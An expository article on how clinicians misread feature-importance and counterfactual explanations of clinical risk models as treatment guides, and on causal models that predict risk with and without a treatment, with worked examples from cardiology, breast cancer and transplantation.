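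Willingness to recommend something is an indirect measure of causal belief. Someone might suggest an office plant without believing that it raises pay, because a plant is cheap and might help. Doctors may be more cautious, because a drug can harm the patient and they know more about the body than most people know about pay. But hardly anyone starts out believing that a plant raises salaries, whereas giving albumin to a patient who lacks it sounds sensible. A doctor may already half believe in the treatment and need only an explanation that draws attention to the low albumin level to recommend it.

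### Reading a contribution as a direction

A SHAP chart does not show what would happen if a feature changed, but some readers infer this from the sign of the feature's contribution. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine correctly read from the chart which features mattered most for an applicant and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also took the chart as a guide to what the applicant should change. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

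A feature's contribution does not show how changing that feature would affect even the model's own output. The contribution compares the applicant with the average, and the score may rise or fall whether the feature is increased or decreased from the applicant's value. The creatinine curve that Lengerich and colleagues found in intensive-care data is a medical example. A patient at the peak of that curve would have a large contribution from creatinine, but the predicted risk would fall whether the creatinine level went up or down.

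Showing people more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. When the interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to choose a favourite and treat the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a more suitable chart did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first interpretation.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current chart cannot answer a question and then offers an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom worked with a SHAP chart. These participants answered ten questions about new applicants. The chart could not settle six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

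| What people had used beforehand | Correct on answerable questions | Recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart with a brief description | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chart and a chatbot that explained its limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chart and a chatbot that explained its limits and offered another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People with a chatbot also got more of the answerable questions right, so it did more than make them cautious. Some of the gain may come from practice, because they had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for the others. Even with the full version, they answered about a third of the unanswerable questions.

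All of these questions were about the model's score, not what would happen to an applicant in the real world. Someone who asks the chatbot what to change needs an explanation other than a SHAP chart, and a counterfactual is an obvious candidate. It would correctly answer the question about the score, but Tešić and Hahn found that explanations of this kind misled people about causes.

### "Then what should I do?"

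For *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, She, Siriaraya and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 cardiologists in Kyoto on software that predicts whether atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, will return after catheter ablation, a procedure that treats it by destroying small areas of heart tissue. An early version highlighted parts of the patient's heart tracing. The final version used SHAP to show how much each of seven named features of the tracing contributed to the prediction. One feature was whether the P wave, the small bump before each beat, lasts longer than 125 milliseconds.

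Seven cardiologists tried the final version with data from 11 patients. They liked the explanations, but a key request in the interviews was "Then what should I do?" One doctor wanted to know what to do about each listed item, and another wanted the system to show which interventions a patient was receiving. The researchers report that physicians saw each feature as a "treatable item", which had not been possible with a highlighted tracing. Physicians apparently saw the features this way because each pattern now had a name and a number.

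She and colleagues warn against this reading because the seven features are signs of atrial fibrillation, while the underlying cause may be heavy drinking or sleep apnoea, neither of which is among them. They recommend cautioning cardiologists about this limitation but did not test whether a caution works. They recorded no treatment decisions in the interviews, and all seven doctors were men at one hospital. Still, the doctors were specialists with at least eight years of experience who use these measurements every day, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the expectation.

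Intensive-care staff in Dresden had a similar difficulty with a mock-up of software that recommends ventilator settings (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026, *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*). Four physicians and four nurses met in separate groups. Both groups could read the feature importance chart and pick out the parameter with an importance of 80%. But one physician wrote, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses doubted they would use the chart at all.

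The physicians reacted much more strongly to explanations in the form of if-then rules, like those in the asthma software, and wanted the rules removed. They feared that less experienced colleagues might learn unvalidated relationships from them, and three of the four wrote that the rules would give a false sense of security. These physicians had helped to develop the system, so they may have been more alert to its limits than most users would be.

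Other studies found a demand for explanations that suggest an action. The cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP for routine use, but many saw value in counterfactuals for "what-if" reasoning. The study suggests that counterfactuals could inform follow-up decisions, but warns about misleading inferences. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average ratings from 3.60 to 4.60. They generally found the explanations potentially helpful for planning care after surgery. The features included snacking and how often patients eat, which look like natural targets for advice. However, the ratings are not evidence that changing either habit would cause remission, and the study does not present them as evidence of clinical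 benefit.

Developers have offered this kind of help since at least 2018, when Prescience, a system that predicted low blood oxygen during surgery, linked the events it predicted to factors that an anaesthetist could modify. In their review of anaesthesia models, Wang and colleagues note that a clinician can't tell what to change from a 78% risk of low blood pressure alone. A list of contributing factors that includes the dose of propofol, an anaesthetic, gives the clinician a place to start. They call such lists directions for clinical reasoning rather than treatment directives, and say that only prospective studies can show whether acting on them helps. This is a fair description of what a list can offer, but the cardiologists' question suggests that many readers will expect more.

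### Explanations beside a recommended treatment

Three experiments recorded treatment decisions. In each, the software recommended a treatment and the explanation accompanied the recommendation.

Two of the experiments concerned sepsis and used versions of the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It groups similar patients from past intensive-care records and estimates which doses would lead to the best survival in each group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for 16 cases each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or the AI's recommendation with a feature importance explanation.

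| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 µg/kg per minute |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute |
| AI recommendation with feature importance | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute |

The shifts are measured from the doses that doctors chose without advice, and only the shifts with AI advice were statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the advice made no appreciable difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them, so ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute for observing decisions. Several doctors also said that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. They were evidently judging whether the list made causal sense, although it only described what the program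 relied on.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis on screen. The clinicians saw the first patient without AI, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and the fourth with a chart comparing alternative treatments. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone.

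The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor treatment as the AI about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions and 33% of the time when they had not seen its advice, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition. Because every clinician saw the conditions in the same order, growing familiarity with the program could also have affected the results, including the higher ratings for the SHAP chart.

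In the transcripts, seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two accepted some part of its advice every time, and three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The other twelve judged the parts of a recommendation separately, for instance giving the recommended fluid but postponing the vasopressor. Some of them used the SHAP chart to try to work out the reason for the advice. One could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function and hydration, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation.

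The chart could not have contained the answer to that question, because it showed why the program had placed the patient in one of 750 groups, and the program chose the treatment in a separate step. A feature can be excellent for recognising a type of patient without being a reason to give that patient fluids. The clinician's scepticism kept them from accepting the advice blindly, but the mismatch between the chart and the treatment was not evidence that the advice was wrong.

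A third experiment found that the wording of an explanation can affect decisions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions before and after seeing software's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted it more readily with the clinical explanation than without it. Higher acceptance was also associated with higher ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability.

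This is a good result for a hospital whose software gives sound advice, but acceptance does not measure whether the advice was right. A clinical explanation gives medical reasons that a SHAP chart lacks, and writing such reasons for a feature that merely predicts the outcome may make a poor treatment more persuasive.

None of these experiments shows what clinicians do when they see a feature ranking without a treatment recommendation, as with the sepsis calculator that displays only a risk and a force plot. They then have to think of a treatment themselves, and the features on the screen are the most obvious place to start.

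### Learning from a wrong label

Doctors who choose a treatment for a bad reason might notice if it does not work as expected. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a similar possibility, using wrong AI classifications rather than feature rankings. The first experiment gave 105 physicians 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether that patient recovered.

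The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 70 − 20 = 50 for both groups. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 in the first group and 51 in the second.

The recovery rates give an idea of what a typical physician would have seen.

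| AI label | Treated, of 30 | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 (65%) |
| Less sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 14.4 (48%) |

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered only because more of them got the drug, but their higher recovery rate seemed to confirm the label. Similarly, asthma seemed protective in the pneumonia data, perhaps because it led to more intensive care. In this experiment, the physicians created the difference themselves, and they could have detected the error by comparing only the treated patients in each group.

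Their rating for the "highly sensitive" group is close to 70, the recovery rate with the drug. Perhaps they paid too little attention to recoveries without the drug, since a typical physician left only three patients in this group untreated. The false label also harmed patients, since about seven more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered if a typical physician had treated everyone.

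Physicians who viewed AI more positively, or who considered this system more reliable, were not significantly more influenced by the labels. In the second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, but the physicians again generally trusted the classification and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

Unlike a SHAP chart, an AI label that describes a patient as sensitive to a drug is a direct claim about treatment. It was also reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first, because they had no other information about the patients and could not check the label against physiology. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how doctors respond to feature rankings, but better evidence that experience may not correct a mistake once doctors act on it. For example, a doctor who gives albumin to nearly every patient with a low albumin level will see some recover but will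 rarely see what happens without the infusion.

### Catching errors and gaining trust

The main argument for explanations is that they help clinicians spot a model's mistakes. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, says that explanations do this and help teams discuss individual patients, but that they do not describe causal mechanisms. The pneumonia models support the argument, since Caruana and colleagues found the misleading patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease because they could read the model's curves. However, they were developers looking for problems in a whole dataset, and they had more time than a doctor with a patient waiting.

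Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested whether explanations help at the bedside. They put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a chart and a screen that showed AI recommendations for treating sepsis, some of them deliberately dangerous. Four explanations appeared next to each recommendation, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

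The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study. The final vasopressor doses were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, so the physicians do not seem to have needed the explanations to reject extreme doses. The researchers acknowledge that the design was flawed because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nobody could have told the two apart from the explanations alone.

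Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing paper reviews earlier studies with mixed results. Explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor advice on psychiatric drugs, but in an experiment with chest X-rays, they improved the accuracy of doctors who did not specialize in reading X-rays. An X-ray has a correct diagnosis, and a doctor can check an explanation against it, for example by looking at the marked area. Doctors have nothing comparable to look at when judging whether changing a feature would help the patient.

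Explanations can also increase trust without any evidence that the model deserves it. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to need intensive care or die within a day. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants agreed slightly that explanations increased their trust in the predictions, with an average of 0.54 for charts of feature contributions and less for counterfactuals and rules. An expert had checked that all five patients would appear high-risk, so participants saw no obviously wrong predictions.

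Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five features that best indicated the patient's high risk, and to revise the ranking after each explanation. Participants made an average of 0.81 changes after seeing a contribution chart and 0.54 after seeing a counterfactual. This suggests that clinicians adjust their view of a patient at least slightly in response to an explanation. The question was about signs of risk, which these explanations can legitimately inform, and the study did not ask about causes or treatments.

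### Would a clinician treat the top feature?

One example explanation in Brown and colleagues' study, a counterfactual, shows why that omission matters. It lists four changes that would take a patient out of the top 5% of predicted risk: a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and a lower concentration of oxygen in the air the patient receives. Turning the oxygen down would reduce the predicted risk but could kill the patient. High oxygen concentrations predict bad outcomes because staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, an example of confounding by indication.

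An intensive-care nurse would probably not make this mistake. The danger is with features whose role is less obvious, which the experiments do not adequately cover.

| Study | What participants saw | Was it known to mislead about the effect of acting? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tešić and Hahn | Counterfactuals about salary | Probably, for items such as the office plant | Causal belief, through advice to a friend |
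| Xuan and colleagues | Contribution charts and curves | Not examined | Understanding of the model's score |
| She and colleagues | Contributions of heart-tracing features | Not examined | Opinions and ratings |
| Jung and colleagues | Feature importance and rules | Not examined | Understanding and ratings |
| Brown and colleagues | Contributions, counterfactuals and rules | Not examined | Trust and ranking of risk signs |
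| Nagendran and colleagues, prescribing | Doses with feature importance | Not examined | Treatment choice |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Recommendations with a SHAP chart | Not examined | Treatment choice, confidence and perceived usefulness |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Advice with SHAP or clinical reasons | Not examined | Acceptance of treatment advice, and trust |
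| Vinas and colleagues | False labels of drug sensitivity | Yes, by design | Treatment choice and belief in the drug |

None of these studies tested whether clinicians would choose to treat a ranked feature known to have no effect on the outcome. The claim that rankings lead clinicians to choose useless treatments is therefore an inference from lay people's responses to counterfactuals, the cardiologists' wish to treat each item and the physicians' trust in false labels. The inference is reasonable, but the sepsis experiments give some reason to doubt that the effect is large, since clinicians compared the explanations with what they knew and often made their own decisions.

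Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors descriptions of hospital patients with cirrhosis and low albumin. The ATTIRE trial found no benefit from infusions to raise albumin in such patients. One group of doctors would see the predicted risk of death, another would also see a chart with albumin at the top, and a third would see the chart with a warning like the one in the salary experiment. The researchers would count the albumin orders in each group. This would also test the warning on clinicians, which none of the studies above did.

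Such an experiment would have to be larger than those above. If 20% of doctors ordered albumin without the chart and 30% with it, and each doctor treated one patient, a study would need about 290 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Doctors who know the ATTIRE results might not order albumin whatever the chart shows. Using an invented disease, as Vinas and colleagues did, would avoid this problem, but doctors could not then use the medical knowledge that may protect real patients.

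## Models built to predict risk with and without a treatment

A doctor who sees low albumin at the top of a feature-importance chart has to guess what an albumin infusion would do. Some models instead predict the patient's risk under each treatment option, such as with and without a drug, which statisticians call prediction under interventions. The difference between the two risks is the expected benefit. Developers can use the same records and software as for an ordinary model, but they have to choose the treatment in advance and find out why past patients received it.

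### Defining the prediction

Before fitting anything, developers need to name the decision, the treatment options, the starting time and the outcome. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, do this for liver transplants. The decision is who should get a donor liver that has just become available. The options for each person on the waiting list are a transplant now, or no transplant now or later. Time runs from that day, and the outcome is death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. In symbols, the model estimates

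Pr(Tᵃ < 3 years | X = x)

where Tᵃ is the time until the outcome if the person followed option a, and X stands for the characteristics known on the day. The wording of the options matters. Someone who misses this liver may get the next one, so "no transplant ever" is a bleaker prospect than "not today".

A careless choice of starting time can make a useless treatment look beneficial. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivors bias-corrected treatment effects* (Xia, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a service with no effect that patients receive exactly one week after leaving hospital. In the paper's data from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, about 17% of patients return within 30 days and 7% within the first week. Patients who return in the first week cannot receive the service. Of every 100 patients, 93 are still at home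 on day seven and 10 of these return later, which is 11%. The service therefore seems to cut readmissions from 17% to 11%. Counting readmissions from day seven for everyone removes the error, because patients at home that day have an 11% risk with or without the service.

### One profile, two kinds of patient

In a hypothetical example, a risk calculator shows the same age, current blood pressure and other values for 1,000 people. Half of them have had high blood pressure for many years, which the calculator does not show. Doctors have prescribed tablets to 400 of these 500 people and to 100 of the other 500. The tablets lower the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a fifth in both groups.

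| | With tablets | Without tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing hypertension | 48 events in 400 (12%) | 15 in 100 (15%) |
| No long-standing hypertension | 4 in 100 (4%) | 20 in 400 (5%) |
| Everyone, raw comparison | 52 in 500 (10.4%) | 35 in 500 (7.0%) |
| Everyone, standardised | 8% | 10% |

The raw comparison makes the tablets look harmful, as in New Zealand's PREDICT equations, because 80% of the people who take them have long-standing hypertension, compared with 20% of those who don't. Standardisation uses the adjustment formula from the albumin example to estimate what would happen if all 1,000 people took the tablets, and then if none of them did:

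P(Y | do(A = a), X = x) = Σ P(Y | A = a, X = x, H = h) × P(H = h | X = x)

Y is the outcome, A is the treatment, X is the displayed profile and H is the history of hypertension. The sum is over the values of H. The risk is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8% with tablets and 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10% without them.

A doctor can use the calculator to get these two figures without knowing the patient's history, but the developers needed the history of the patients in their data. If the doctor knows the history, a model that includes it can give more specific figures: 15% against 12% for a patient with long-standing hypertension, and 5% against 4% for a patient without it.

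### What the formula assumes

Within each half, people who take tablets and people who don't must be alike in everything else that affects their risk. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and a partial record of the confounder does not satisfy it. Suppose the records mention long-standing hypertension in only half of the people who have it, whether or not they take tablets. Standardisation gives a risk of 10.0% with tablets and 8.3% without. The tablets still falsely appear to raise risk, by 1.7 percentage points, down from 3.4.

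The formula also requires overlap: every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving either option. If doctors had prescribed tablets to all 500 people with long-standing hypertension, the records would include no one in that group without tablets, and so no data from which to estimate the 15% directly. Software would often still produce a number by extrapolating from other patients. This problem is most likely when doctors agree that a group needs treatment, because almost everyone in the group then gets it.

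Finally, the treatment has to be well defined. "Tablets" may cover several drugs and doses, prescriptions that patients never collected, and people who have taken the same drug for ten years without trouble. If most treated people in the records are long-term users, the 8% may not apply to a patient who starts today.

A randomised trial addresses confounding and overlap by design. Van Geloven and colleagues say trials are the only data source that lets ordinary prediction methods predict outcomes under interventions. They add that trials are often too small and admit too narrow a range of patients, so most developers combine trials with health records or use records alone.

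### Trial effects on top of a baseline risk

PREDICT Breast, a British online tool unrelated to the New Zealand equations, helps women decide about further treatment after surgery for early breast cancer. It takes the baseline risk from cancer registries. The treatment effects come from pooled randomised trials, according to *Independent validation of the PREDICT breast cancer prognosis prediction tool*. A woman and her doctor enter her details and see her estimated survival with and without treatments such as chemotherapy and hormone therapy.

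*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) describes version 3.0 of PREDICT, fitted to data from 35,474 women diagnosed with breast cancer in eastern England between 2000 and 2017. Its features include age, year of diagnosis, tumour size and grade, and the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. PREDICT uses separate models for tumours with and without oestrogen receptors, and a third model for deaths from other causes.

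If a treatment multiplies the hazard of dying from breast cancer by a hazard ratio HR, and other causes of death are left aside, then

risk with treatment = 1 − (1 − risk without treatment)^HR

If chemotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.75 (an invented figure), a woman with a ten-year risk of 20% would have a risk of 15.4% with chemotherapy, a benefit of 4.6 percentage points. A woman with a 5% risk would benefit by only 1.2 points. The Cambridge Breast Unit usually advises against chemotherapy if the predicted benefit is 3 points or less and recommends it if the benefit is above 5. Between these limits, the decision depends more on other factors, including what the woman wants. Version 3.0 also counts the deaths from other causes that chemotherapy and radiotherapy can bring about, which matter most when the benefit is small.

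An outdated baseline can lead to unnecessary treatment even if the trial results are correct. The previous version, 2.2, relied on data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since then. It classified 10,053 women in a West Midlands dataset as medium or high risk, which would have made them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 reclassified 3,821 of them (38%) as low risk.

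In registry data from other parts of England, the predicted number of breast cancer deaths was within 10% of the observed number. This is good evidence for the predicted risks under the treatments women actually had, but it does not test the predicted benefit of chemotherapy, which depends on the trials. Grootes and colleagues also assumed that everyone who had chemotherapy had the same standard type, although some women had newer or stronger drugs.

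The baseline should be the risk without the treatment in question. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* describes the version 3.0 baseline as reflecting outcomes averaged across treated patients. If the tool used the treated risk of 15.4% in the example above as the untreated risk, it would predict a benefit of 3.6 points instead of 4.6. Older women present a different problem because they vary widely in health and are more likely to die of causes other than breast cancer. A woman who dies of heart disease in the third year gets little of the ten-year benefit of chemotherapy.

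### Risk without a statin

QRISK3's scores already include some of the benefit of statins that patients started later. The same combination of records and trials can correct this. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, estimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a person who never starts a statin. They used English general-practice records of 1,678,727 people aged 40 to 85 who had neither the disease nor a statin prescription at the start. Over a median of 8.9 years, 237,806 of them (14%) started a statin.

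Xu and colleagues fitted 92 models, one for each sex at each year of age. From the date of a person's first statin prescription, each model multiplied that person's hazard by 0.75, a figure from trials. Because this term accounts for the drug's effect, the rest of the model describes risk without the drug.

Correcting for statins started later raised the predicted risks only slightly. The average rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men aged 65, and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of that age. This moved the average 65-year-old woman above the British threshold of 10% for offering a statin. But few people changed category overall, and the number of people to screen to prevent one event hardly changed, so the error of ignoring later statins made little difference to treatment decisions in this population.

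The method assumes that statins cut everyone's risk by a quarter, regardless of how long they are taken. Xu and colleagues could not test this assumption in their validation, because they used the same figure to estimate when people on statins would have had their events without the drug. For example, if the event rate is constant, a person who started a statin after four years and had a heart attack after eight would have had it after seven years without the drug (4 + 0.75 × 4). If the figure is wrong, the model's predictions and the outcomes used to check them would be off in the same direction.

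### Imitating a trial with health records

If no suitable trial exists, developers can try to estimate the treatment effect from records by imitating a trial, a method known as target trial emulation. *TrialEmulation* (2024) presents software for this. Researchers first write a protocol for the trial they would have liked to run. The paper's example is a trial of a glucose-lowering drug and the five-year risk of cardiovascular events in people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers then search the records for people who would have been eligible, group them by whether they started the treatment at that point, and adjust for the reasons behind that choice. Eligibility, treatment and follow-up all begin at the same time, which prevents the error in Xia and colleagues' example. Confounding remains possible because the drug was not assigned at random.

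*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) applies this approach to risk without statins. It imitates a single-group trial in which nobody starts a statin for ten years. Of the 6,814 participants in MESA, an American heart study, 4,149 were eligible because they were aged 40 to 75, had no cardiovascular disease, had not used statins before, and had an LDL cholesterol between 70 and 190 mg/dL. Many participants started statins during the ten years. The usual way to handle this is to stop following people when they start a statin and give more weight to similar people who have not started one.

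An earlier analysis, *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, used weights of this kind on the records of 2,974,812 British patients, so it did not need to take the statin effect from trials. Among people who never started a statin, the observed odds of an event were about 12% higher than a standard model predicted. The weighted model's predictions were almost exactly right on average.

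Keogh and van Geloven's liver model estimates risk with and without a transplant, using records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. Transplant recipients enter the analysis on the day of their operation. To estimate risk without a transplant, the researchers chose a series of dates and followed everyone who was still waiting on each date, as if starting a new trial each time. The average predicted three-year risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Some of this gap could exist because transplant recipients were selected for being fit enough for surgery, but only a very strong hidden confounder could explain most of it.

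### The second visit

A model that worked at a patient's first visit can go wrong at the next. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, describe a person whose systolic pressure falls from 140 to 130 after starting blood pressure tablets. Suppose the model first put the risk at 10% without tablets and 8% with them, using a relative risk of 0.8 from a trial. At the second visit, it might lower the 10% to 9% because the blood pressure is lower, then multiply by 0.8 for the tablets, which gives 7.2%. This counts part of the tablets' benefit twice, even though they only had the effect the model had already predicted.

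One solution is to keep entering 140, the last reading before treatment. This assumes that blood pressure would have stayed at 140 without treatment, and it becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors. For such cases, Sperrin and colleagues estimate each treatment's effect through the risk factors it changes, such as blood pressure or weight. They have to assume that if two treatments change a risk factor equally, they also have the same effect on the disease through that factor. This assumption is fairly plausible for blood pressure but looks doubtful for HDL cholesterol, because some gene variants that raise HDL are associated with a lower coronary risk and others with a higher one.

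Fixing weights at their causal values can make predictions less accurate, because the model can no longer use the tablets box as a clue to a patient's past. Sperrin and colleagues therefore propose a two-part model. An ordinary prediction model estimates risk at the first visit, when taking tablets may count as a sign of higher risk, and a separate causal model handles every later change. In the records of 4 million British patients, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points with causal weights throughout and 0.1 with the two-part model.

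### Checking a prediction for the option not taken

Developers check an ordinary risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. They can't check predictions of risk without treatment this way for patients who were treated, because those patients' untreated outcomes were never observed. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* covered 13 studies of models that predict risk with and without a treatment, and Keogh and van Geloven report that none of the studies had assessed the predictions.

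Checking predictions for a treatment option only against the outcomes of patients who happened to follow it can be misleading. In the invented example, the correct risk without tablets is 10%, but 7.0% of the people without tablets had an event, so a correct model would seem to predict too many events and a model that wrongly predicted 7% would look perfect. The analysis of 2,974,812 patients used this kind of check, so its near-perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears.

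Keogh and van Geloven instead weight each person by one divided by the probability of receiving the option they received, given their history.

| People without tablets | Number | Probability of no tablets | Weight | Events | Weighted people | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing hypertension | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 500 | 75 |
| No long-standing hypertension | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 | 500 | 25 |
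| Total | 500 | | | 35 | 1,000 | 100 |

The weighted risk is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, so the correct model now passes and the wrong one fails. When people switch treatment during follow-up, the method stops counting them at the switch and updates the weights of those who remain. It therefore needs data on when each person started and stopped treatment, and on their reasons, which can change over time.

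In simulations, the weighted method correctly identified both good and bad models. When Keogh and van Geloven broke its assumptions, the method was still less biased than the simple comparison in 58 of 64 cases. For the liver model, the observed risk was 0.98 times the predicted risk without a transplant and 1.06 times with one. The model ranked patients fairly well without a transplant (a concordance of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) but poorly with one (0.56). It is therefore much better at identifying who will do badly while waiting than who will do badly after surgery.

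This check relies on the same assumption as the model. If nobody had recorded the history of hypertension, every person without tablets would get a weight of 2, the weighted risk would stay at 7.0%, and the wrong model would pass the check.

A trial's control group provides a cleaner test of how well a model predicts risk without treatment, but using only that group discards half the data. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen (2025) warns that averaging a model's performance over both groups can lead developers to pick the worse model. Chen instead reweights the treated patients so that they resemble untreated patients.

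### Patients at high risk and patients who benefit

Hospitals often give extra care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, assuming these patients will benefit most. Suppose a hospital can phone 100 of 200 patients after discharge.

| Invented group of 100 patients | Readmissions without a call | Readmissions with a call | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 40 | 39 | 1 |
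| Confused about new medicines | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Choosing patients by predicted risk selects the first group and prevents one readmission, while choosing them by predicted benefit selects the second and prevents six. If a treatment has the same relative effect on everyone, as PREDICT Breast assumes, ranking patients by risk or by benefit usually gives the same order, ignoring side effects. The rankings differ when the relative effect varies between patients.

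Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, distinguish prognostic features, which are associated with the outcome whatever the treatment, from predictive features, which are associated with the size of the treatment effect. This meaning of "predictive" is narrower than the one used for ordinary prediction models. The distinction matters for Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, two genomic tests for breast cancer. They were designed to estimate the risk of recurrence, and researchers still debate to what extent they also identify women who benefit from chemotherapy, according to *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*.

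Svensson and colleagues apply SHAP to models of treatment benefit. This ranks features by how much they contribute to the estimated benefit, so it can suggest whom to treat. However, a high rank does not make a feature a treatment target. Age might rank first because a drug works better in younger people, but clinicians cannot change a patient's age. Even when they can change a feature, its rank does not show that changing it would help.

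A patient with a low predicted risk may still benefit from treatment. *Effectiveness and safety of statins in type 2 diabetes* used British records to emulate a trial of starting statins, and reported results separately for each band of predicted cardiovascular risk. HealthDay's *Statin initiation beneficial in T2DM regardless of cardiovascular risk* (2026) reports that, in every band, people who started a statin had lower mortality and less major cardiovascular disease. People who agree to take a preventive drug may also look after themselves better in other ways, so the benefit could be smaller than it appears.

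When asthma programmes like Intermountain's review their members, they may see a low predicted risk either because a member's asthma is stable or because the programme is keeping it under control. *A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches* points out that ordinary prediction models often cannot tell these cases apart, although only patients whose asthma is stable without the programme can safely leave it.

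### Trials of targeting by benefit

There is still little evidence that hospitals do better when they prioritise patients by predicted benefit rather than by risk. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* studied Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Care teams that prioritised patients by predicted benefit saw fewer emergency visits and hospital stays than teams that prioritised by risk. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two approaches, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

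In a 2022 trial, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, used a model that predicts benefit to choose 9,959 patients at low risk of readmission and randomly assigned them to usual care or to a programme of medication checks, appointments and weekly calls. Readmission rates were 7.7% with the programme and 8.2% without it. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1.6 percentage points to an increase of 0.6, so the result is inconclusive.

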